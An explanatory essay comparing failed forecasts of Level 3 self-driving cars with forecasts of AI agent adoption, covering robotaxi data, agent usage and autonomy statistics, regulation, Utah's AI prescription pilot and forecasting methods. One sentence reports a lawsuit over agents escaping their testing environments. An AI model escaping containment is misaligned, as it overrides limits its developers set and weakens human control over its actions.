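The carmakers and TechInsights disagree partly about which step in this cycle is the cause. Demand was weak, as BMW and Mercedes-Benz say, but the handover problem had helped limit what the product could do. A Level 3 system for ordinary motorway speeds would settle the matter, but nobody has yet offered one to buyers. The carmakers' explanation will look more plausible if one goes on sale and buyers still ignore it, and TechInsights' will if carmakers keep postponing such systems or restricting them to slow traffic.

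### Robotaxis grew past Level 3

Many forecasters expected Level 3 to come before Level 4. But driverless taxis, which are Level 4, became a much larger business than Level 3 cars while Level 3 was still on sale in Germany. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had opened its service to the public in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). It had about 4,000 cars in October (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*) and adds about 50 million driverless miles every quarter (El Español, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026).

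The best public data come from California's regulator. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, 50 per cent more than a year earlier. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles there in the third quarter, about 580,000 km a day. At that rate, they take less than ten hours to cover the 228,000 km estimated for all American Drive Pilot cars.

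Rides fell 3 per cent from the second quarter to the third, after Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months, and cars drove 47.9 per cent of their miles without a passenger. The news site Semafor reported the plan for 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, citing people familiar with it, so the plan is weaker evidence than a launch date announced by a carmaker. Morgan Stanley's estimate that China could have a million robotaxis by 2035 is a long-range market forecast like those that failed for Level 3, and *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026) cites it alongside a warning that the technology remains expensive to develop.

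Robotaxis show that a company can accept full responsibility for driving and still expand. They also offer some support for the handover explanation. Waymo's remote staff helped cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter, about once every 330 km, but the cars don't depend on them to prevent a crash within ten seconds. Those staff are also trained and on duty, unlike the owner of a Level 3 car.

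Level 3 and Level 4 also differ as businesses. Stiller considers them similarly demanding technically, but he points out that carmakers sell Level 3 to people who drive themselves, while robotaxis serve passengers in big cities. A robotaxi can earn fares for much of the day. Waymo's figures imply about 20,000 km per car each quarter, against an assumed 2,000 km in 18 months for a Drive Pilot car, so Waymo can spread its fixed costs over far more driving. It also collects evidence faster. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter, including minor contact, or 6.0 per million miles, whereas nobody can calculate such a rate for Level 3.

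The comparison does not show that private cars would have met the forecasts without the handover. No carmaker sells a private Level 4 car either, though Underwood's panel had expected one for freeways by 2019.

### Errors about the world and errors of method

Some of the errors came from facts that were hard to foresee. In 2016, a careful analyst could not have known how long the UN working group would take, how much proof manufacturers would want, or how good supervised systems would become. Some errors of this kind are unavoidable.

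Forecasters could have avoided their errors of method with what they knew at the time. The most obvious was relying on interested parties, since the consultants and survey panels drew on carmakers and their engineers. Forecasters with no commercial interest can also adopt the industry's optimism if they accept its launch plans. Canalys had no cars to sell and still made one of the largest errors.

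Forecasters also treated launch dates as adoption dates, but adoption depends just as much on the system's price, the conditions it can drive in, how many models and countries it is available in, and how many buyers choose it.

Their models also made no explicit allowance for products that never arrive, as happened with four of the seven first promises. A model that only moves the launch date treats a cancelled product as a late one, so its forecast still includes sales that will never happen.

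A rough calculation shows the difference that better methods might have made. Allowing for the three-year delay reduces Canalys's forecast to 1.45 million cars. If only three in seven planned systems reach customers, that falls to about 620,000, and if 5 per cent of buyers choose the option, it falls to 31,000. Canalys may already have allowed for some buyers declining the option, in which case the last step corrects too much. Nobody could have known these exact values in 2016, since they come from the later record, but a forecaster could have included all three factors with cautious guesses.

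Even the corrected figure is about 30 times the likely number. The rest of the gap arose because only a handful of luxury saloons offered Level 3, in Germany, two American states and, briefly, Japan. A better method would have removed most of the error, but to come close, a forecaster would also have had to expect manufacturers to be so cautious.

Some later forecasts use broader categories, which makes them less likely to be obviously wrong. In 2023 S&P Global Mobility forecast that Level 2+ and Level 3 together would reach at least 31 per cent of new sales by 2035. That could come true without a single Level 3 car being sold. Combining the two may suit a supplier of sensors, which can sell to both markets, but it hides the change that earlier forecasters got most wrong, the move to cars that let the driver stop watching the road.

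## How far the record applies to AI agents

Counting Level 2+ and Level 3 cars together obscures whether a person still has to watch the road, and forecasts of "AI agents" can have the same problem. If a consultancy predicts that half of all companies will use agents by a certain year, staff might check everything those agents do, or nothing. The Level 3 record is a poor guide to agents that people check, but a much better one to agents that a regulator allows to work unchecked.

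### Two events to forecast

Supervised use is widespread when a large share of the people or firms in a field regularly hand tasks to agents, review the results and take responsibility for them. For example, a programmer has an agent write and test code, then reads the changes before accepting them.

Approved autonomous use is widespread in a field when a public authority has approved AI agents to act there without step-by-step review, the provider is responsible for their errors, and the agents handle a large share of the work. An example would be a system that renews most of a country's routine prescriptions with no doctor checking each one.

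| | Supervised use | Approved autonomous use |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the work | The user | Nobody, at each step |
| Who answers for errors | The user or the user's employer | The provider |
| Permission needed | Usually none | A public authority's approval |
| Closest driving level | Level 2 | Level 3 |

As with cars, an agent's column depends on whether its provider still requires supervision. An agent could work for six hours without asking a question and still belong in the first column if supervision is required. It moves to the second when its provider tells customers they need not check its work and accepts the consequences.

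The match with Level 3 isn't exact. A Level 3 driver has to be ready to take over within seconds, while an authority might approve an agent that never needs urgent help, which would be closer to Level 4. Approval and liability can also be separate. A shop that lets an agent issue refunds without review is itself liable for them and needs no authority's permission. That use fits neither column, and it could become very common.

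People who build with agents have their own scales. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* discusses a ladder by the programmer Steve Yegge that runs from using no AI to building a system that coordinates many agents. It argues that a single rung no longer describes someone who runs many agents at once. Yegge's ladder measures how much a user delegates, whereas SAE's levels depend on who must monitor the driving and who is the backup. A programmer at the top of Yegge's ladder can therefore still be liable for all of the code.

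### How people use agents now

The most detailed public data on adoption come from OpenAI's Codex, an agent for coding and, increasingly, other computer work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that its weekly users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI employed or paid most of the researchers, so the study has the same weakness as a carmaker's figures. OpenAI's *The next era of knowledge work* reported more than 5 million weekly users.

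Whether that counts as widespread depends on the measure. The table compares people who used ChatGPT or Codex over 28 days, and the text the two products generated for them.

| Group, June 2026 | Share of users who used Codex | Codex's share of generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Business accounts outside OpenAI | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

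Heavy users account for the gap between the columns. Codex produced 17.6 per cent of the text generated by lawyers and other legal staff with business accounts, but only 1.9 per cent of the average user's text. A forecaster would already call agents common in legal departments if they counted text, but not if they counted people.

Estimates of agent use also depend on how an agent is defined. Johnston and colleagues found that 60.3 per cent of exchanges with Codex used an outside tool, but so did 21.9 per cent of exchanges with ChatGPT. Defining an agent as AI that uses tools would therefore count many ordinary ChatGPT users as agent users.

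Use of AI agents has grown fastest outside software. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reported that between August 2025 and early June 2026 the number of non-developers using Codex grew 137-fold among individuals and 189-fold in organisations, both from a small base. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of GitHub projects, also found rapid growth since March 2025, mostly from a few tools.

Business surveys give higher figures. In McKinsey's survey published in November 2025, 23 per cent of respondents said their organisations were scaling up an agent system somewhere in the business, and another 39 per cent said theirs were experimenting with agents. In any single business function, such as marketing or IT, no more than 10 per cent said they were scaling one up. McKinsey defined agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps. The published shares don't separate agents whose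 work is reviewed by staff from agents that work alone, so they can't show how close approved autonomous use is.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer to measuring supervision. Anthropic timed how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1 per cent of stretches grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat as many new users arrived.

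People gave the agent more freedom as they got used to it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for users with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often. They did so in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong.

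Anthropic also classified about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of the actions were software engineering. The figures are rough because Claude did the classifying, one action at a time. A person may also have reviewed work later without Anthropic being able to see it.

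### What agents can do, and how reliably

Agents can do considerably more than most people let them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model completes tasks of that length half of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

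Progress is less clear on work that nobody can check automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also had models design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. But newer models were "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

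A time horizon measures capability at 50 per cent success. An agent that succeeds half the time can be very useful to a supervisor who discards the failures, but no authority would approve a prescribing system with that success rate. The horizon at a much higher success rate is shorter, and it is more relevant to approved autonomous use.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) measures success on everyday tasks of the company's own researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates.

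| Task | Completed without human help | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 46% (October) | 23% (March) |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 35% (October) | 13% (March) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% (August to October) | — |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% (August to October) | — |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over, so the increase may not be purely a gain in ability. Even with the increase, its agents fell short or needed help on more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, although OpenAI's staff know them better than almost anyone. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI says "humans are still central to AI development".

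Frequent failures haven't slowed the use of coding agents inside OpenAI. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* valued researchers' use at list prices, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reported 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday by mid-August. An agent that fails often can still spread quickly if someone competent checks its work, which is how Level 2 cars spread.

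### The rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that a person can understand the output, override it and stop the system. Organisations that use them must assign competent people to oversee them, but the act doesn't require anyone to approve every step. For most of these uses the provider assesses its own compliance, so an agent could comply with the act without any authority having approved it.

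The original deadline for those duties was 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, and the EU's governments and Parliament both backed fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The first date is a delay of 16 months, about the average for the Level 3 cars that eventually launched.

Liability law is changing sooner. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to apply a revised product liability directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by defective software can claim against its maker without proving negligence. Businesses that lose money because an agent made a poor decision generally can't claim under the directive.

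The United States has no equivalent federal law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three most serious proposals for advanced models.

| Proposal | Who tests models | Main power or duty |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verifiers | Government can block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards |
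| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards, required levels of human oversight, liability for unintended actions |

FRONTIER began as a bipartisan bill in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill's requirements for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, which increase with the size of the developer.

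The SAFE draft would come closest to the change in responsibility at Level 3, because it would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. That would be about the end of 2028 if Congress passed it in mid-2027, which would be quick for a discussion draft.

All three proposals would regulate models, but approval for autonomous use covers particular jobs. A licence to release a model wouldn't settle whether an agent built on it may prescribe medicines or file a tax return on its own. Carmakers faced a similar division between type approval and national traffic law.

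In a few fields, authorities have already allowed software to act alone. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a clinician interpreting the image. In the 900-patient trial behind the decision, it correctly identified the disease 87.4 per cent of the time and its absence 89.5 per cent of the time. IDx-DR does only one task, so it is not an agent in the usual sense. Its approval also has an operating domain, as the FDA said it should not be used on pregnant patients, people with persistent vision loss or those who had had certain eye treatments.

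In 2026 Utah became the first US state to let an AI chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, according to Constantin's *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026). The company Doctronic runs the pilot, and the state's medical board wants it stopped. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) explains that state and federal law technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. In October a doctor's blog post, Yesil's *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (2026), still described regulators as allowing the renewals.

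Utah's waiver resembles China's Level 3 pilot schemes more than a German type approval. It lets one company operate in one place and sets no general standard that other companies could meet.

### Where the driving record applies

Agents share the handover problem. People who have used Claude Code for longer approve fewer of its actions individually, much as drivers in the five-day simulator study came to trust the car more. Unlike a driver, one person can also supervise several agents at once. Johnston and colleagues found that 28.6 per cent of Codex users at OpenAI ran five or more agents at once at some point in a single week. The most intensive 1 per cent of staff ran about 71 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock, which is more than anyone can follow closely.

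Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt agents more often, which suggests that they haven't stopped paying attention. But an interruption shows only that the user noticed something. Because agents are doing more, users could interrupt more often while also missing more errors. Drivers' average takeover times had a similar limitation.

Liability could also make agent providers as cautious as carmakers, because a provider that tells customers they don't need to check its agent's work can no longer blame them for missing an error. Supervised agents avoid this problem and already have millions of users, so providers are in much the same position as BMW and Mercedes-Benz were when Level 2+ became good enough to replace Level 3.

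Providers already face some legal risk for what agents do. California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their testing environments, according to EconoTimes. The incidents happened in OpenAI's own testing, so it could not blame a customer for poor supervision.

Narrow permissions reduce the use of agents just as they reduced the use of Level 3. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 per cent of prescriptions are renewals, half of those are for medicines on an approved list, and 70 per cent of those involve no complication that calls for a doctor. An agent approved for only these renewals could handle 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 21 per cent, of prescriptions. If only Utah, which has about 1 per cent of the American population, allows it, the agent would handle about 0.2 per cent of prescriptions nationally, even if every eligible patient used it.

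IDx-DR, an AI test for diabetic eye disease, shows that a product can be approved and still be little used years later. Wu and colleagues (2023), in *NEJM AI*, searched a national database of American insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023 and found that the test was one of only two kinds of medical AI with more than 10,000 claims. The database doesn't cover every patient, but tens of millions of Americans have diabetes, so the test had reached a very small share of them five years after authorisation.

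### Where it doesn't

Software reaches users much faster than cars do. A Level 3 buyer needed a new luxury car with redundant brakes, while an existing ChatGPT customer can start using Codex the same day. Even Level 2 took about nine years to pass 15 per cent of new car sales. But heavy use of agents is expensive. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, and the top tenth used at least $23,000 worth, so few other employers will use agents as heavily at those prices.

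Most uses also need no prior approval. A company can let an agent rewrite its website and gradually stop checking the agent's work if the results are good. The Level 3 record is therefore a weaker guide to supervised use. Agents could also do a great deal of unsupervised work that is never counted as approved autonomous use, and a forecast based only on approvals could miss most of it.

Many mistakes by AI agents can be undone, unlike a car crash. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file, for example. Anthropic put the share of irreversible actions at 0.8 per cent, which seems to support this. That is still about 8,000 actions in its sample of a million, though some may have been tests. The share would probably be higher in fields where authorities require approval, because they usually require it where mistakes are hard to undo.

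An AI agent can also hand over control more easily than a car, because it can usually save its work and wait for a person when it meets a problem, while a car on a motorway has to keep driving or find somewhere to stop. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, though it is less certain whether it stopped at the right moments. Waiting is not a safe option for agents that trade shares or run a power grid, where a pause can itself cause harm.

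Agents can build up a safety record far faster than Level 3 cars did. By the 3/N rule, it takes 300,000 tasks without a serious error to show that the serious error rate is below one in 100,000. The American Drive Pilot cars probably had about 114,000 sessions in 18 months. If each of 5 million weekly Codex users gave it one task a week, they would reach 300,000 in about ten hours. But the record is only reliable if someone notices the errors. A crash is obvious, but a wrongly renewed prescription may cause harm weeks later that nobody traces back to it.

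AI agents are also improving faster than driving systems did. Drive Pilot's top speed in Germany rose from 60 to 95 km/h in about three years. At the rate METR measured, an agent's time horizon would double about ten times in the same period, though the trend may not hold. Developers could use some of that added ability to make agents reliable enough to approve, or to check the work of other agents.

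### What sets the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organisations will limit how fast society changes. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They don't regard such limits as permanent, and want institutions to look for faster ways to test drugs. Two of them made an earlier version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which compared AI with electricity and the internet.

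Kapoor and colleagues regard self-driving cars as safer than human drivers, and they cite resistance to them as a case of people defending the status quo at the expense of progress. The Level 3 record only partly supports this, because weak demand also held Level 3 cars back.

Data on Codex support the idea that organisations affect how much people use agents. All three groups that Johnston and colleagues studied had access to the same product, but the share of people using it ranged from under 1 per cent to nearly all. The researchers attribute the difference partly to access to files, managers' expectations and ways of reviewing work. They compare agents with electric motors, which raised factory output substantially only after owners redesigned their buildings around them, a change that took decades.

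The same study gives a good reason to expect faster change. Legal and recruiting staff at OpenAI hardly used Codex in January 2026. By early April it produced about 20 per cent of their generated text, and within another month about 75 per cent. The case is unusually favourable, because OpenAI had run training sessions and wanted its staff to use the product, but the organisational change still took months. Johnston and colleagues point out that a firm can try a new way of working with agents cheaply, without rebuilding a factory.

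Some people expect AI to speed up its own development so much that past technologies will be a poor guide. Their main recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its central estimate as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and no clear bottleneck. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop their successors, less than a year away, but allows that the estimates could be wrong. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its estimate.

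These two positions differ less about approved agents than they may seem to. Research inside an AI company needs no licence or patient consent, so faster research there would not show that hospitals or banks will speed up too. Anyone who expects fast deployment in regulated fields must also believe something else, such as that much better systems will persuade authorities to waive their rules. Utah's decision is one piece of evidence for that, but its medical board's objections suggest that the argument may last a long time.

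### Forecasts of agents that can already be scored

Forecasts of supervised agents have done better than forecasts of Level 3. In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. Its *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published that month, declared the goal met. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

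OpenAI set the goal, defined it and measured the result, so this is weaker evidence than a sale to the public. It estimated in November that agents completed 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided, so a claim that agents "can" do such tasks may be made even when they don't complete most of them on their own. The carmakers that missed their first dates had promised something harder, a product that customers could use without supervising it.

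The consultancy Deloitte made a more independent forecast in November 2024. It expected a quarter of companies that used generative AI to launch agent pilots or proofs of concept in 2025, and half to do so by 2027. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 62 per cent of respondents were at least experimenting with agents. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because an experiment may be less than a pilot and McKinsey included companies that didn't use generative AI. On this evidence, Deloitte was probably too cautious, although a pilot is an easy milestone to reach.

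Mowshowitz also judges the acceleration of AI research at Anthropic to be several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that many readers had considered too fast.

There is no comparable record for approved autonomous use of AI agents, because few forecasters have named a field, an approving authority and a date. OpenAI's next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is not such a forecast. The company describes a system that works under human supervision, and no public authority has to approve it first.

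## Building a forecast for regulated AI agents

The driving record suggests a procedure for forecasting when public authorities will let AI agents work unchecked:

1. Define the event so precisely that two strangers would agree on whether it had happened, and name the public source that will settle it.
2. Split the event into milestones, such as approved, on offer and widely used.
3. Start from a base rate that includes the promises nobody kept.
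4. Adjust it for differences from the past cases, and write down each difference and the size of its effect.
5. Give probabilities for a range of outcomes instead of a single year.
6. Set dates for checking the milestones, and score the forecast at the end.

A forecasting question needs a data source that can settle it, and this is easy to overlook. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 forecasting questions, and an expert checked 100 of them by hand. The expert had to void three, each because the data needed to settle the question was unavailable. A 2019 forecast of how many Level 3 cars Germans would buy would have had the same problem, because nobody publishes the number.

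### A base rate from the carmakers' promises

Of the seven first promises of Level 3, carmakers kept none on time, one within a year of its due date, two within two years and three within three years. An on-time launch is still possible, so the estimated rate should be above zero. A common correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 1/9, or 11 per cent. Bosse and colleagues used the same correction to estimate a rate of 3.9 per cent from three void questions in 100.

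Simple counts work poorly when some promises are much older than others. By early December 2026, Stellantis's system was 23 months overdue and Audi's was 95. If Stellantis launched now, it would be less late than BMW was. It is too early to say that Stellantis failed to launch within 26 months of its promised date, but leaving it out would discard 23 months of evidence.

When a company hasn't yet kept a promise, the outcome is still unknown, and statisticians call the case "censored". Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and they handle it with the Kaplan–Meier estimate. *An Introduction to Survival Statistics* explains that the event doesn't have to be a death, so here it can be a product launch. According to *Survival Analysis Part I*, each case counts in the calculation for as long as the event is known not to have happened.

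At each launch time, the forecaster counts the launches, d, and the promises still open just before it, n. The share of promises still undelivered, S, is the product of (1 − d/n) over all launch times so far.

| Months after due date | What happened | Open just before | Calculation | Share undelivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Honda launched | 7 | 1 × 6/7 | 86% |
| 17 | Mercedes-Benz launched | 6 | 0.857 × 5/6 | 71% |
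| 23 | Stellantis still open, no later data | 5 | No change | 71% |
| 26 | BMW launched | 4 | 0.714 × 3/4 | 54% |
| 41, 47 and 95 | Kia, Hyundai and Audi still open, no later data | 3, 2 and 1 | No change | 54% |

A promised system therefore has an estimated 46 per cent chance of reaching customers within 26 months of its due date. The median delay is unknown because more than half of the promises remain undelivered at 95 months.

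Without the four open cases, only Honda, Mercedes-Benz and BMW are left. The share of promises undelivered then falls to 67 per cent at 2 months, 33 per cent at 17 months and zero at 26 months, so the median delay appears to be 17 months and every promise seems certain to be kept. *Kaplan Meier*, part of the documentation for the statistics package reliability, describes the same mistake in engineering, where leaving out items that haven't failed yet makes a product look much less reliable than it is.

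A promise should also stay in the calculation after the company gives up on it. All four companies that cancelled or indefinitely postponed their systems did so within 16 months of the due date. If their promises were dropped at that point, only two would still be open when Mercedes-Benz launched at 17 months, and one at 26 months, which again gives a median of 17 months and a 100% estimated chance of delivery by 26. StatsDirect's *Kaplan-Meier Survival Estimates* points out that the method assumes censored cases have the same prospects as the cases researchers continue to follow, which is plainly untrue of a cancelled product. Audi had still not delivered in December 2026, so its promise belongs in the calculation for all 95 months.

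The 46 per cent is based on so few promises that its margin of error is tens of percentage points, so it is only a starting point for a forecast.

### Multiplying the steps

A launch is only one step towards wide use. Suppose a forecaster wants the chance that, in one regulated field by the end of 2030, approved agents work unchecked for at least a tenth of eligible users. The following figures are illustrative, and each assumes that the steps above it have already happened:

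- An agent is capable enough to do the job: 0.9
- The authorities provide a legal route: 0.6
- A provider accepts liability: 0.5
- At least 10 per cent of eligible users adopt it: 0.3

The result is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.081, or about 8 per cent, even though three of the four steps have at least an even chance.

The multiplication is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and reasoning, calls the usual misuse the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50 per cent chance, which put Trump's overall chance at about 2 per cent, but he won. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who imagined Trump passing the first four stages should have become much more confident about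 the last two. He adds that people often overlook other routes to the same outcome, and that they prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list can make anything look unlikely.

The same error can affect the agent forecast. Suppose the four figures are averages over two equally likely futures. In one, agents prove reliable, which makes regulators, providers and users all more willing. In the other, agents disappoint.

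| Step | Agents prove reliable | Agents disappoint | Average | Given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Legal route | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| Provider accepts liability | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| At least 10% adopt | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| All four | 0.36 | 0.005 | | 0.18 |

The averages are the same as before, but the chance that all the steps happen is now 18 per cent instead of 8. If agents have won legal approval and a provider has accepted liability, agents are probably reliable, so adoption is more likely too. If the steps were perfectly correlated, the chance would be 30 per cent, the probability of the least likely step.

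Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* defends the method. Yudkowsky had used Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people for later revival) would work as an example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, though he agreed that it is hard to fully imagine what one would believe after several surprises. He pointed out that businesses often use chains of conditional probabilities to estimate how many people will complete a series of steps, and that this works much better than guessing the final figure directly.

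Some uses of agents need no approval, so the legal step drops out. Without it, the original chain gives 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 13.5 per cent, instead of 8 per cent. In the version with two futures, the result rises only from 18 to 21 per cent, because what persuades regulators also persuades providers and users. These higher figures are forecasts of unchecked use in general, not of approved use.

### Whether these methods improve accuracy

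There is fairly good evidence that using base rates improves forecasts. In four annual tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, forecasters who had up to an hour of training in probability were 6 to 12 per cent more accurate than those without it. Of the techniques taught, comparison with similar past cases was most clearly linked to accuracy. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) found that, for real projects, forecasts based on the outcomes of similar past projects predicted both cost and time better than the common alternatives. Traditional cost estimates often just add a fixed 10 per cent for risk, according to *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, a British government publication.

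The benefit is less clear when AI models do the forecasting. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, using 100 questions. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Asking for a base rate first improved the typical score of about 0.21 by 0.011, too small a change to rule out chance. Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning, a formal way of updating on evidence, worsened the score by 0.030.

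Splitting a question into parts has a more mixed record. In experiments with 280 people, MacGregor and Armstrong's *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994) found that it improved estimates of very large, uncertain quantities but often made other estimates worse. People who estimated the annual number of American car accidents directly were typically wrong by a factor of 93, compared with 1.9 for those who estimated the parts and multiplied them. But for the number of Argentines who emigrated to the United States each year, splitting increased the typical error from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47. Errors in the parts can also compound. If two parts are each 20 per cent too high, their product is 44 per cent too high.

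Splitting can also bias a probability upwards. In experiments reported in *Support Theory* (1994), people judged an event more likely when its description listed the different ways it could happen. People would probably think Utah more likely to end its prescription programme if the question mentioned a lawsuit, a patient's death and a change of governor as possible causes. Listing ways to succeed could therefore make a forecast of success too high, and listing hurdles could make it too low.

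Splitting a question into parts exposes contradictions in people's forecasts. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) asked 96 people to forecast three decisions, including whether Theresa May would call an election within 30 days. They then asked how likely each decision-maker was to succeed and what chance of success that person would need before acting. Nearly 64 per cent of participants had made at least one forecast that contradicted their later answers.

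The most recent test slightly favours splitting questions into subquestions. Bosse and colleagues gave an AI forecaster three to five subquestions for each of 500 questions, and its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The version with subquestions scored better in 94.4 per cent of the resampled comparisons, just short of the usual 95 per cent standard. It also had extra research, gathered two days later, which may explain some of the gain.

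These results suggest splitting a sales forecast, such as Canalys's for Level 3, into parts, because the quantity is large and uncertain. For a probability, it seems safer to estimate it directly first, then compare that estimate with the product of the steps' probabilities. If the two differ widely, the forecaster should find out why before choosing either.

### Prescription renewals in 26 states

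A forecaster could ask whether, on 31 December 2030, AI agents will be renewing prescriptions for ordinary patients in at least 26 US states, with the state's permission and with no clinician reviewing each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. The forecaster could resolve the question using the agreements and rules that state agencies publish.

On that wording, even Utah may not count yet. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that doctors were still reviewing every renewal in Doctronic's pilot there in July 2026. According to Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, doctors review renewals beforehand for the programme's first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000. A question that said only "without a doctor" would leave it unclear when Utah should start to count.

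The early results are encouraging but limited. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and that Doctronic's own physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. The agent would therefore have renewed a prescription against a doctor's judgement in about 6.5 per cent of all cases, though a disagreement need not mean that a patient would have come to harm. If none of the first 250 patients suffers serious harm, the 3/N rule puts the upper limit on the rate of serious harm at about one in 83. After 1,250 patients without serious harm, the limit would be one in 417.

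*AlphaBet* (2026), which describes an AI forecasting system, recommends comparing the pace an outcome requires with the current pace. To reach 26 states by the end of 2030, 25 more would have to follow Utah in four years, or more than six a year, compared with one in 2026. Even if the number of states doubled every year, it would reach only 16 by the end of 2030 and pass 26 during 2031. Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system gained permission in two states within five months, but was still limited to those two in mid-2025.

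The table turns this into explicit inputs. The values are illustrative judgements, and each is conditional on the events in the rows above it having happened.

| Milestone | Chance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
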